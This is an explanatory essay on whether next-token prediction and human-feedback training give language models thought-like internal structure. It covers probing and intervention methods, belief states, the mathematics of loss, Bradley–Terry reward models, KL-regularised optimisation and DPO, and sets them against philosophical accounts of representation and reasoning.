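# How next-token prediction and human feedback could give language models thought-like internal structure

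## What the two kinds of training do, and what would count as thought-like structure

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Neither stage includes an instruction to work anything out silently before answering. Yet researchers who examine finished models report finding intermediate results, plans and concepts inside them that never appear in the output. They disagree about whether this is something like thought or a very good imitation of what thought produces.

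That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) complain that people use "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses and then talk past one another. So it helps to settle what the two kinds of training do, and what would count as evidence of thought-like structure, before looking at any experiments.

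### How a model turns text into probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This starting vector is the same wherever the token occurs. The rest of the model's computation is arithmetic on vectors.

The dominant design is the transformer, a stack of layers that all do the same two jobs. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the vector at "it" can pick up information about "class". Then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

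vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention result + MLP result

The running total at each position is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes it as a shared communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it. An early layer can write an intermediate result into the stream and a later layer can use it, without the result appearing in the model's output. An intermediate result that a model computes and uses in this way is a hidden step. The architecture allows hidden steps but does not guarantee them.

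After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the number *e* to each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and only three continuations exist, "are", "were" and "is", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

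### Prediction first, then feedback

A model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does, start out random, so its predictions are useless at first. In next-token prediction, the model is trained on real text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. After each batch, the weights are adjusted slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner call a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

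Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model. They usually begin by training it on good answers that people have written or selected for a range of prompts. Feedback training comes next. In its standard form, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and a second model learns from many such pairs to predict which answers people will favour. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. In current post-training, another AI model can also do some of the judging, and where a program can check the answer (a sum, or code that must pass tests), the check itself can supply the reward. Rewards from such checks have helped to produce models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They also make it harder to say which part of post-training caused a given change.

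Training a model to predict tokens doesn't rule out that it reasons, because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favors only reproduction, yet it produced eyes. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't reason because it only predicts tokens. That argument also overlooks post-training. Rejecting it doesn't show that any particular model has thought-like structure, which would require examining the model's internals.

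### Reading information out is not the same as finding it in use

Researchers look for representations. In machine learning, the word often means any activity between input and output, which makes the claim that models have representations trivially true. A more useful, narrower definition is that a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation uses. Testing whether a pattern carries information requires a different tool from testing whether later computation uses it.

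A probe tests whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from that activity. If it does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity contains the information. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can intervene by changing the internal activity in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

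A probe can show that a model's internal state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model's final vector holds just two numbers, both +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The output step uses only the first number, writing "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. A probe trained on the second number will distinguish plural from singular subjects perfectly, even though the model never uses that number. Interventions can show which number the model uses. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model still writes "are" if the second number is set to zero, but writes "is" if the first is changed to −1.

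The opposite mistake is possible if the toy model's output step adds the two numbers. Zeroing either one still leaves a positive total, so the verb stays the same even though the model uses both. Real networks often hold the same information in several places, so a failed intervention doesn't show that the information was unused, as Barez and colleagues warn.

In real models the vectors have thousands of numbers and no labels, so researchers have to find the right pattern before they can change it. One method, amnesic probing, trains a probe, takes the direction *w* along which the probe separates the two cases, and subtracts from the activity *h* whatever lies along that direction:

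new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / *w* · *w*) *w*

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can erase it from the model's activity and check whether the model still does the task. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues that erased information about grammatical number. The model then got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is evidence that it had been using that information. In another method, called patching, researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes to match.

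Erasing information from a model to test whether the model uses it can give results that are hard to interpret. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding tries to turn theories of representation into laboratory procedures, and points out that the same vector carries information about many properties at once. To complete "The man with the children … at us", a model may need the number of each noun and also the grammatical structure that makes "man" the subject. An attempt to erase the information about number could damage the information about structure, and if the model then chose the wrong verb, we couldn't tell which loss caused the error.

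A powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself, rather than by detecting structure already in the model. The usual check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real property. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

### Four tests for thought-like structure

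"Thought-like structure" is a term of convenience for representations that carry hidden steps and pass four tests.

1. **Read-out.** A simple probe recovers the content from the model's internal activity.
2. **Cause.** Changing the content inside the model changes the answer in the way the content predicts.
3. **Range.** The same representation serves more than one task.
4. **New cases.** The process still works when the wording, the particulars or the combination of elements is unfamiliar.

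Read-out rests on an old idea in philosophy, that one thing can stand for another by carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. Fred Dretske set the bar very high: a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and the right background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that a state which meets this standard can never be wrong, so a theory that allows for mistaken representations needs something looser. Most recent work uses mutual information, the amount by which uncertainty about one thing falls when you learn the other:

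I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The difference between them is the information Y carries about X. Harding shows that a successful probe guarantees a minimum value for this difference, but that is a weak requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. It carries information about the streets, which people use to navigate, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, which they don't.

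The causal test, which has the broadest support, requires that changing an internal state change the model's output in the way the state's content predicts. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that try to explain representation in natural terms have converged on two conditions: a state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Shea, whose theory many of these papers draw on, describes internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and serve some task. The test specifies the kind of change because damaging almost any part of a network will change its answers. Yetman notes that using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk isn't using it as a map. Changing "plural" to "singular" inside a model should change the verb and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

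Harding and Yetman disagree about whether a representation must be useful across many tasks. Harding defines representation relative to a single task, which suits experiments because an experimenter always has a particular task in mind. Yetman objects that this gives up most of what makes representations worth talking about. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets between any other two places in the city. Yetman's broader requirement seems right for judging whether a model has thought-like structure. A pattern that helps with only one type of question could be a representation by Harding's standard, but it might just be part of a narrow routine, so it would be weak evidence of anything general.

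The test on new cases draws on Yetman too, who ties representation to behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, including conditions the system never actually meets. It also draws on Shea's account of reasoning, which separates computations that depend on particular contents from computations that run the same way whatever the content is. A disposition to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is the first kind. Inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" is the second kind, because it doesn't matter what P and Q are about. An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner describe, shows how to test for the difference. Models trained only on text in which subject and verb stood side by side still got agreement right when many words came between them, even though no stored example could have supplied those answers directly.

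### Who would ask for more

Harding requires that a representation can be wrong, which can be tested. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe for the subject's number reads "plural" from the model's internal activity, and pushing that activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the model's internal state was plausibly mistaken about the subject. Yetman would drop Harding's condition, because a good map used upside down reliably leads to failure but is still a map. The condition may be too strict as a requirement, but the test is very informative because it explains errors as well as successes.

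A stricter requirement is that a state must have the *function* of tracking something. If a frog's nerve cell fires at flies and occasionally at bees, firing at a bee is a mistake only if the cell's function is to detect flies. Many theories say that a state gets its function from its history, through either evolution or learning. Prediction gives internal states the function of tracking text, but some philosophers doubt that it also gives them the function of tracking the world the text describes. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can provide this second function, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If they are right, feedback could change what a model's states are *about* without creating any new mechanisms. The four tests can't settle that, since two states might behave identically in every experiment and differ only in their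 history.

Some theories of reasoning are stricter still. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, and no probe result would establish that a model does this. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require sentence-like representations and logical rules that operate on them. Buckner is at the permissive end. He wants his account to include animals, and he accepts inference guided by similarity and useful rules of thumb. A model that passed all four tests would come close to reasoning in Buckner's sense but might fall well short of Boghossian's standard.

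### Shallow mimicry comes in degrees

The rival explanation is shallow mimicry, in which output resembles reasoning but comes from stored patterns or narrow rules that fail when the case changes. The philosopher Ned Block described its purest form in a thought experiment published in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every possible exchange, looks up whatever the user has just typed, and returns the stored reply. Because this machine could hold an intelligent conversation without working anything out, Block argued that good conversation alone can't prove intelligence.

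No actual language model is that machine. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different strings of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Less extreme versions are much harder to dismiss. A system might retrieve the nearest stored case when it finds no exact match. Yetman imagines a translator that files English words by pairs of letters. Given "kitty", which it has not stored, it finds that the word shares letter pairs with "kitten" and returns *chaton*. Yetman counts the letter-pair files as representations, and they do fit Yetman's definition, but they are shallow. The translator would presumably mishandle "kitchen", which also shares letter pairs with "kitten". So showing that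 a system has representations doesn't show that it does more than mimic.

Narrow rules that work in common cases are further along the spectrum. The rule "match the verb to the nearest noun" correctly produces "The keys are", but it also produces "The keys to the cabinet is". A model with enough such rules could pass most ordinary exams. The most sophisticated sceptics hold roughly this view of language models, saying that they do well wherever the training data is dense and become unreliable outside it. A narrow rule can easily pass the read-out and causal tests, so the case against this view depends largely on the tests of range and new cases.

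The range has no sharp boundary, and one model may fall at different points on it for different tasks. It matters that both sides say beforehand what would change their minds. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* asks sceptics in particular for a test that someone could run, that would apply equally to a human or an animal, and that nobody revises once a system has passed it. The request is fair, and it applies just as much to enthusiasts, who ignore the evidence if they treat each success as reasoning and each failure as a slip.

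The four tests concern what information a system holds and what it does with it, so neither passing nor failing them would show whether a model is conscious. Gilestro, who argues strongly for machine intelligence, deliberately does not address whether there is anything it is like to be such a system. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of those they cite think consciousness depends on living bodies, and others think transformers lack features, such as feedback loops, that leading theories of consciousness require.

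## Theory: what accurate prediction requires a model to represent

Next-token prediction comes with an exact score, the loss, and the theoretical case for thought-like structure is about what it takes to make that score low. At each position in a text, take the probability *q* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute −log *q*. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, a token that it gave a half costs 1 bit, and a token that it gave an eighth costs 3. The loss is the average over all positions:

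loss = average of −log *q*(next token | context)

### The part of the loss that training can remove

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because people don't write predictably. Suppose that in some context writers continue with each possible token with probability *p*, and the model gives that token *q*. The expected cost splits into two parts:

−Σ *p* log *q* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

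The term −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the text, and it does not depend on the model. The term Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) is the divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. If writers continue with "are" 80 per cent of the time and "were" 20 per cent, the entropy is 0.72 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an expected loss of 1 bit, so its divergence is 0.28 bits.

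The same split holds for the average over all contexts, and training can shrink only the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses the split to interpret how loss falls as models grow. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the unpredictability as a floor on loss that more data or larger models cannot lower.

Scoring a model on each next token also scores it on the whole text, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) sets out this factorisation before criticising the method. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss on a text is minus the log of the probability the model assigns to the entire text. A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would produce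 complete proofs, alibis and bad arguments as often as people do. This doesn't show that training gets close to that ideal.

More context makes text more predictable, and more training data lets a model use more context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formula in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The strongest statistical link between tokens *n* places apart weakens roughly as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, and the noise in an estimate from *P* training tokens shrinks as *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>. The greatest distance at which the link stands out from the noise therefore grows as *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. If the unpredictability left after *n* tokens of context approaches its floor as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, the loss above that floor should fall as *P*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>. The predicted exponents matched those of small transformers that they trained on children's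 stories and Wikipedia articles. So a model that has learned the local patterns of language can still reduce its loss by using connections across longer stretches of text, where reasoning ought to help.

### Why the culprit's name is hard to predict

The best-known illustration comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA (transcribed in Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and a trail of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says, "The criminal's name is", and the model has to predict the next word.

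If a detective story has five equally likely suspects, a language model that ignores the clues has a loss of log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits, when predicting the culprit's name. A model that works out the answer has a loss close to zero. The text depends on the author's reasoning about who did it, so representing the crime would lower the loss. The same applies to a worked sum, a legal judgment or a report of a chess game.

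A model can save some of those bits without using the clues, though. Suppose the culprit turns out to be the most helpful character 60 per cent of the time, and each of the other four 10 per cent of the time. A model that has learned only this rule about the genre has an average loss of 1.77 bits, so following the evidence can save at most that much more. When Huang suggested that naming the murderer takes "a fair amount of reasoning", Sutskever was more careful than some who repeat his example. He answered that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept, and that networks might have a limitation which thinking out loud could address.

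*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) works out how much tracking a hidden fact improves prediction in a simpler case. Some texts state the right attribute of a thing, and others state one picked at random from a list. Suppose half the texts are truthful and the list has four entries, including the right one. A model that has memorised the facts but can't distinguish the two kinds of text should give the right attribute a probability of 62.5 per cent, because random texts also state it a quarter of the time, and each wrong one 12.5 per cent. Its best possible loss is 1.55 bits. A model that can distinguish them has a loss of 0 bits on truthful texts and 2 bits on random ones, for an average of 1 bit. The saving of 0.55 bits is the mutual information between the kind of text and the next token. This makes Sutskever's intuition exact. Tracking something the text never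 states reduces the best possible loss by the amount of information it adds about the next token, beyond what the model already has.

### No room for a table

A model could in principle get the lowest possible loss with no structure at all, by storing the right probabilities for every context, much as Block's imagined machine stores replies, but there are far too many contexts to store. There are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible strings of twenty tokens (50,000<sup>20</sup>). Even if only one in 10<sup>60</sup> made sense, 10<sup>34</sup> would remain, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10<sup>13</sup> different strings of that length. Cagnetta and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to measure the unpredictability of text by counting. The number of contexts grows exponentially with length, so they used trained models to estimate the unpredictability instead.

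A model therefore has to compress, which means treating new contexts as similar in some respect to those in its training data. Sutskever, who emphasizes this point, told Huang that to compress data really well you must extract the hidden secrets in it. He gave an early example from OpenAI, in which a small network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews developed a unit that tracked whether the review was positive.

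A model that must compress could do so in several ways. It could group contexts by their last three words, match each new context to the nearest stored one, keep a few thousand rules of thumb, or simulate the author. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, offer a comparison from astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted the planets' positions in the sky well, but it also implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to us as at other times. Checking only positions in the sky would not have revealed that error.

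### Belief states

Suppose that a process with hidden conditions produces the text. An ideal predictor then has to keep track of how probable those conditions are, given the text so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, and it contains all the information in the text so far that helps predict the rest. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state by that property, as a vector from which one could generate the whole remaining text with the right probabilities.

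Coin A lands heads 90 per cent of the time and coin B 50 per cent. Someone repeatedly tosses one of them out of sight, and after each toss swaps it for the other with probability 0.1. We see only the results. The first coin tossed is equally likely to be A or B, and it lands heads.

1. **Weigh the evidence.** A head from coin A had probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a head from coin B had probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the probability that it was A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643.
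2. **Allow for a swap.** The probability that A is in use for the next toss is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1 = 0.614.
3. **Predict.** The probability of another head is 0.614 × 0.9 + 0.386 × 0.5 = 0.746.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule:

new belief = *b T*<sup>(x)</sup> / (*b T*<sup>(x)</sup> **1**)

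Here *b* is the current list of probabilities, and *T*<sup>(x)</sup> is a table giving, for each pair of hidden conditions, the chance that the process outputs *x* and moves from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the coin example, the formula does the weighing and the swap in a single step.

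The number of heads so far is not enough to predict the next toss, because their order also matters. The probability of a head is 0.617 after a head and then a tail, but 0.653 after a tail and then a head, because the more recent toss is stronger evidence about which coin is now in use. Shai and colleagues point out that a predictor therefore has two separate tasks. It has to learn how the process works (the two biases and the rate of swapping), and it has to work out from each new text which condition the process is in. Even someone who built the coin-tossing machine would still have to infer its current condition from the tosses.

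In the coin example, the belief can be calculated from the prediction, because the probability of a head is always 0.5 + 0.4 × (the probability of coin A). Finding that belief inside an accurate model therefore wouldn't be very surprising. Shai and colleagues describe a more revealing process, which repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. The reader doesn't know where in the cycle the text began. After "01" the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10" the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the prediction is the same even though the beliefs about the position in the cycle differ. Those beliefs lead to different predictions for the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after "10".

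So if each internal state only had to serve the next prediction, there would be no reason for a model to separate these two cases when it reads the second digit. Shai and colleagues tested whether small trained transformers do separate such cases. Any reason to separate them has to come from later in the text.

### Later tokens train earlier states

It does come from later in the text, because attention lets later positions read vectors at earlier ones. An error at position 40 partly depends on what the model computed at position 12. When the training program works out how to adjust the weights, it traces the error back through that connection. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the training signal for the computation at position *i* as a sum:

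signal at *i* = effect on the loss at *i* + effects on the losses at *i* + 1, *i* + 2 and so on

If computing something now would make a later token easier to predict, training pushes the model towards computing it, even when it doesn't help predict the next token.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether that signal matters. One of their tasks starts with a run of random tokens, and the rest of each sequence consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in that run. A two-layer model can solve the task by using the first layer to mark each token that comes just after an "A" and the second to collect the marked tokens. Marking helps the model predict only the tokens after the random run, because those within it are unpredictable. Rofin and colleagues trained some models normally and others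 with a method proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2024, which stops later losses from adjusting earlier computations. None of the models trained with that method learned the task.

They found another route by which such features arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that helps at position 40 will also run at position 12, even if it isn't useful there. The researchers tested both routes on an easier task, where the second half repeats the most common token of the first half. Probes for "most common token so far" did worst during the random run when both routes were blocked, and restoring either one improved them. This makes apparent foresight harder to interpret, because a feature that appears early may be preparation for later tokens or a side effect of learning a calculation that helps at other positions.

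An ordinary transformer uses one vector at each position both to predict the next token and to store information for later. Monea and colleagues inserted an extra token after each real one, so that the real token's vector carried information forward and the extra token's vector made the prediction. They trained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.68 billion weights, and the separated design had the lower loss at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest and 0.068 for the largest (in natural-logarithm units). Part of this gain came from the extra computation, since a control with the same extra step but no separation also improved, though its loss was still about 0.02 higher than the separated design's. The remaining gap suggests that vectors in ordinary models store information for later use, which makes the immediate prediction somewhat worse, but it doesn't show what that information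 is.

During this stage of training, the later tokens come from a human writer, so the training signal favours states that help predict what the writer did next. It can strongly favour preparing for later tokens without rewarding planning, in the sense of steering the model's own output. A state that anticipates the end of a sentence could still help with steering once the model starts writing.

### Three gaps in the argument

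So far the theory gives reasons for a model to track hidden conditions, follow clues and prepare ahead, but it does not prove that a model will do these things.

Models with very different internal mechanisms can have exactly the same loss. Hu and colleagues prove this with a language that has only two sentences, ACA and BCB, each equally common. The second letter is always C, so the vector that a model uses for its output can be identical after A and after B. To predict the third letter, the model looks back at the first one and copies it. Its predictions are perfect, yet its output vector after the first letter is not a belief state, because it is the same for both sentences. The proof covers only the output vector. The difference between A and B must still be represented somewhere in the model, because the model needs it to copy the first letter.

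Teoh and colleagues make this a general point about transformers. Older recurrent networks had to compress everything they had read into a fixed-size summary. A transformer can reread its whole context at every step, so it doesn't have to keep a compact, up-to-date summary, and they argue that it often learns shortcuts that fit the training data but generalise poorly. They propose an extra training objective that makes each final vector predict the next one. In the ideal case, this provably produces belief states, while next-token prediction alone does not. I think this is a good argument against the claim that a model *must* maintain a tidy internal picture of the situation. It is a weaker argument against the claim that a model computes hidden steps, because a model that can reread the clues in a detective novel still has to work out who committed the crime.

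The loss is also an average over tokens, and tokens that call for reasoning are rare. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, reducing the loss on the culprit's name from 2.32 bits to zero lowers the average by only 0.00002 bits. An improvement of 0.001 bits on every token, which might come from predicting punctuation better, would lower the average more than forty times as much. Hu and colleagues analyse an extreme case, a path-finding puzzle in which a simple shortcut predicts every step except the first. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only that one token provides a training signal for finding the path. They prove that learning this step is at least as hard as learning whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, a problem on which gradient-based training is notoriously bad.

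However, an ability that is rarely needed can still matter. Tracking who knows what would help predict one word in a detective story, and also words in news reports, emails, plays and court transcripts. These small reductions in loss add up if a single mechanism serves all of these cases, but not if each needs its own narrow trick, and we can't tell from the loss in advance which is true.

Finally, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A model with 48 layers therefore has at most 48 rounds of attention and transformation to build one result on another before it outputs a token, too few for a problem that needs a thousand steps in strict order. If the model writes down intermediate steps, it can read them back and start again from the bottom layer, which is one reason writing out reasoning helps. Sutskever told the podcaster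 Dwarkesh Patel that models are bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good when allowed to think out loud.

Limited depth rules out long hidden calculations. It also makes preparing results early more valuable, since a later position may not have enough layers left to redo the work. In Rofin and colleagues' task, for instance, the first layer has to mark the tokens that follow "A" before the second can collect them.

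It also favours approximations. A model that updated its belief about the coins one toss at a time would need a thousand steps for a thousand tosses. But each possible swap weakens the influence of all earlier tosses by at least a fifth (on a log-odds scale), so tosses more than twenty places back have almost no effect. A model could therefore get close to the lowest possible loss by weighing only the last twenty tosses, without keeping a running belief.

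### Does a predictor only predict?

Opponents also start from the training objective. The linguist Emily Bender argued, first with Alexander Koller and then with other co-authors, that a system trained only to predict text can do no more than mimic it, a view now known by the shorthand "stochastic parrot". They reason that the training includes only text, not the things the words are about or the purposes for which people wrote them, so even fluent output can reflect only patterns in the wording.

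NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports Sutskever's view that a network learns a representation of the process that produced the text, and that the text is "a projection of the world". For example, he said that a network trained only on text will still put red closer to orange than to blue, because the way people write about colours reflects how they look. This is a good answer to the claim that text contains no information about the world, but more information doesn't settle whether a model's states are *about* colours or only about colour words, which is the philosophical question of function.

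The other part concerns the objective, and here the critics' inference is weak. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that they confuse levels of optimisation, which amounts to the redescription fallacy. It makes the same comparison with natural selection and adds that, according to one influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, so if training by prediction ruled out thought, it would rule out human thought too. This reply seems right, because an objective determines which mechanisms score well but not which of them training will find.

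This reply also weakens the enthusiasts' case. If the objective doesn't determine the mechanism, then doing well on the objective doesn't reveal the mechanism either. When Sutskever told Patel that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it, he inferred the mechanism from the score, as the skeptics do, but drew the opposite conclusion. The post makes a smaller version of this inference when it argues that training by prediction leaves the inner workings open, then suggests that in the abstract they probably look like a world-model, the same as ours. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

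The post's own arithmetic example shows why. It suggests, in what it calls an oversimplification, that children learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". A memorised list of small sums predicts that word just as well. But there are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so a low loss on their sums would rule out a list. It wouldn't show that the model carries digits from right to left, as children learn to do. The model might instead estimate the size of the answer by one method and get the last digit by another. Finding out which procedure it uses would require looking inside the model or finding sums on which the two procedures give different answers.

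## Theory and rater studies: what human feedback rewards

Next-token prediction scores a model on text that people have written. In feedback training, the model writes its own answer, and its score depends on how a judge rates the whole answer. Mathematical analysis shows which answers this training makes more likely, and studies of raters show what those answers tend to have in common.

### Turning choices into scores

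Researchers call the model that learns to predict people's choices a reward model. It is often a copy of the language model with a new output layer, and it gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to the choices:

P(*y*<sub>1</sub> preferred to *y*<sub>2</sub>) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>))]

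If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should choose it 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead they should choose it 88 per cent of the time. As in next-token prediction, the loss is minus the log of a probability, here the one that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>))

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winning answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the losing one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that only differences between scores matter. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so the scores rank the answers but don't measure whether any of them is good.

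### High reward at a price

Developers then train the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × divergence of π from π<sub>ref</sub>

π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The divergence is the measure used earlier to compare a model's predictions with real text. It now measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving.

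Without that price, the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this would happen even if the reward captured people's wishes perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives careful answers to a question 20 per cent of the time and terse ones 80 per cent of the time. Careful answers earn a reward of 1, terse ones earn 0, and β is 0.5.

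1. **Careful answers:** 0.2 × e<sup>1/0.5</sup> = 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48.
2. **Terse answers:** 0.8 × e<sup>0</sup> = 0.8.
3. **Divide by the total, 2.28:** careful answers rise to about 65 per cent, and terse ones fall to 35 per cent.

Giving careful answers every time would earn the full reward of 1 but carry a penalty of just over 0.80, leaving slightly less than the 0.2 the model gets by not changing. A smaller β allows a bigger change. At β = 0.1 the optimal model gives careful answers over 99.9 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 it does so only 23 per cent of the time.

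Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the reward counts as evidence of 7.39 to 1 in favour of careful answers, just as a head counted as evidence for coin A. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that control researchers already knew the result. The formula also implies that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero.

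### Reaching the same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from this formula. They solved it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π\*(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to calculate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

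loss = −log σ(β log [π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)])

In the worked case, the first term is 0.5 × log(0.649/0.2) = 0.59 for careful answers, and the second is 0.5 × log(0.351/0.8) = −0.41 for terse ones. They differ by exactly 1, the original gap in reward. So developers can train directly on the pairs of answers, and the target is the same if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and there is enough data.

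### Does reweighting rule out new computation?

The formula suggests that feedback selects among things a model can already do. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. We want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. On this view, any thought-like structure came from prediction, and feedback only changes how often it shows in the model's answers.

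That is probably right about much of what feedback does, but the formula doesn't establish it, partly because the rule about zeros hardly ever applies. A transformer gives every token some probability, and an answer that starts at one in a million can reach even odds against answers with zero reward if its reward is 6.9 (at β = 0.5). But in practice, training may never sample such an answer, and so never reward it.

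The formula also reweights whole answers, while the model writes them a token at a time. To reach the target, it has to favour tokens that tend to lead to high-scoring answers:

π\*(token | text so far) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(token | text so far) × average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's completions

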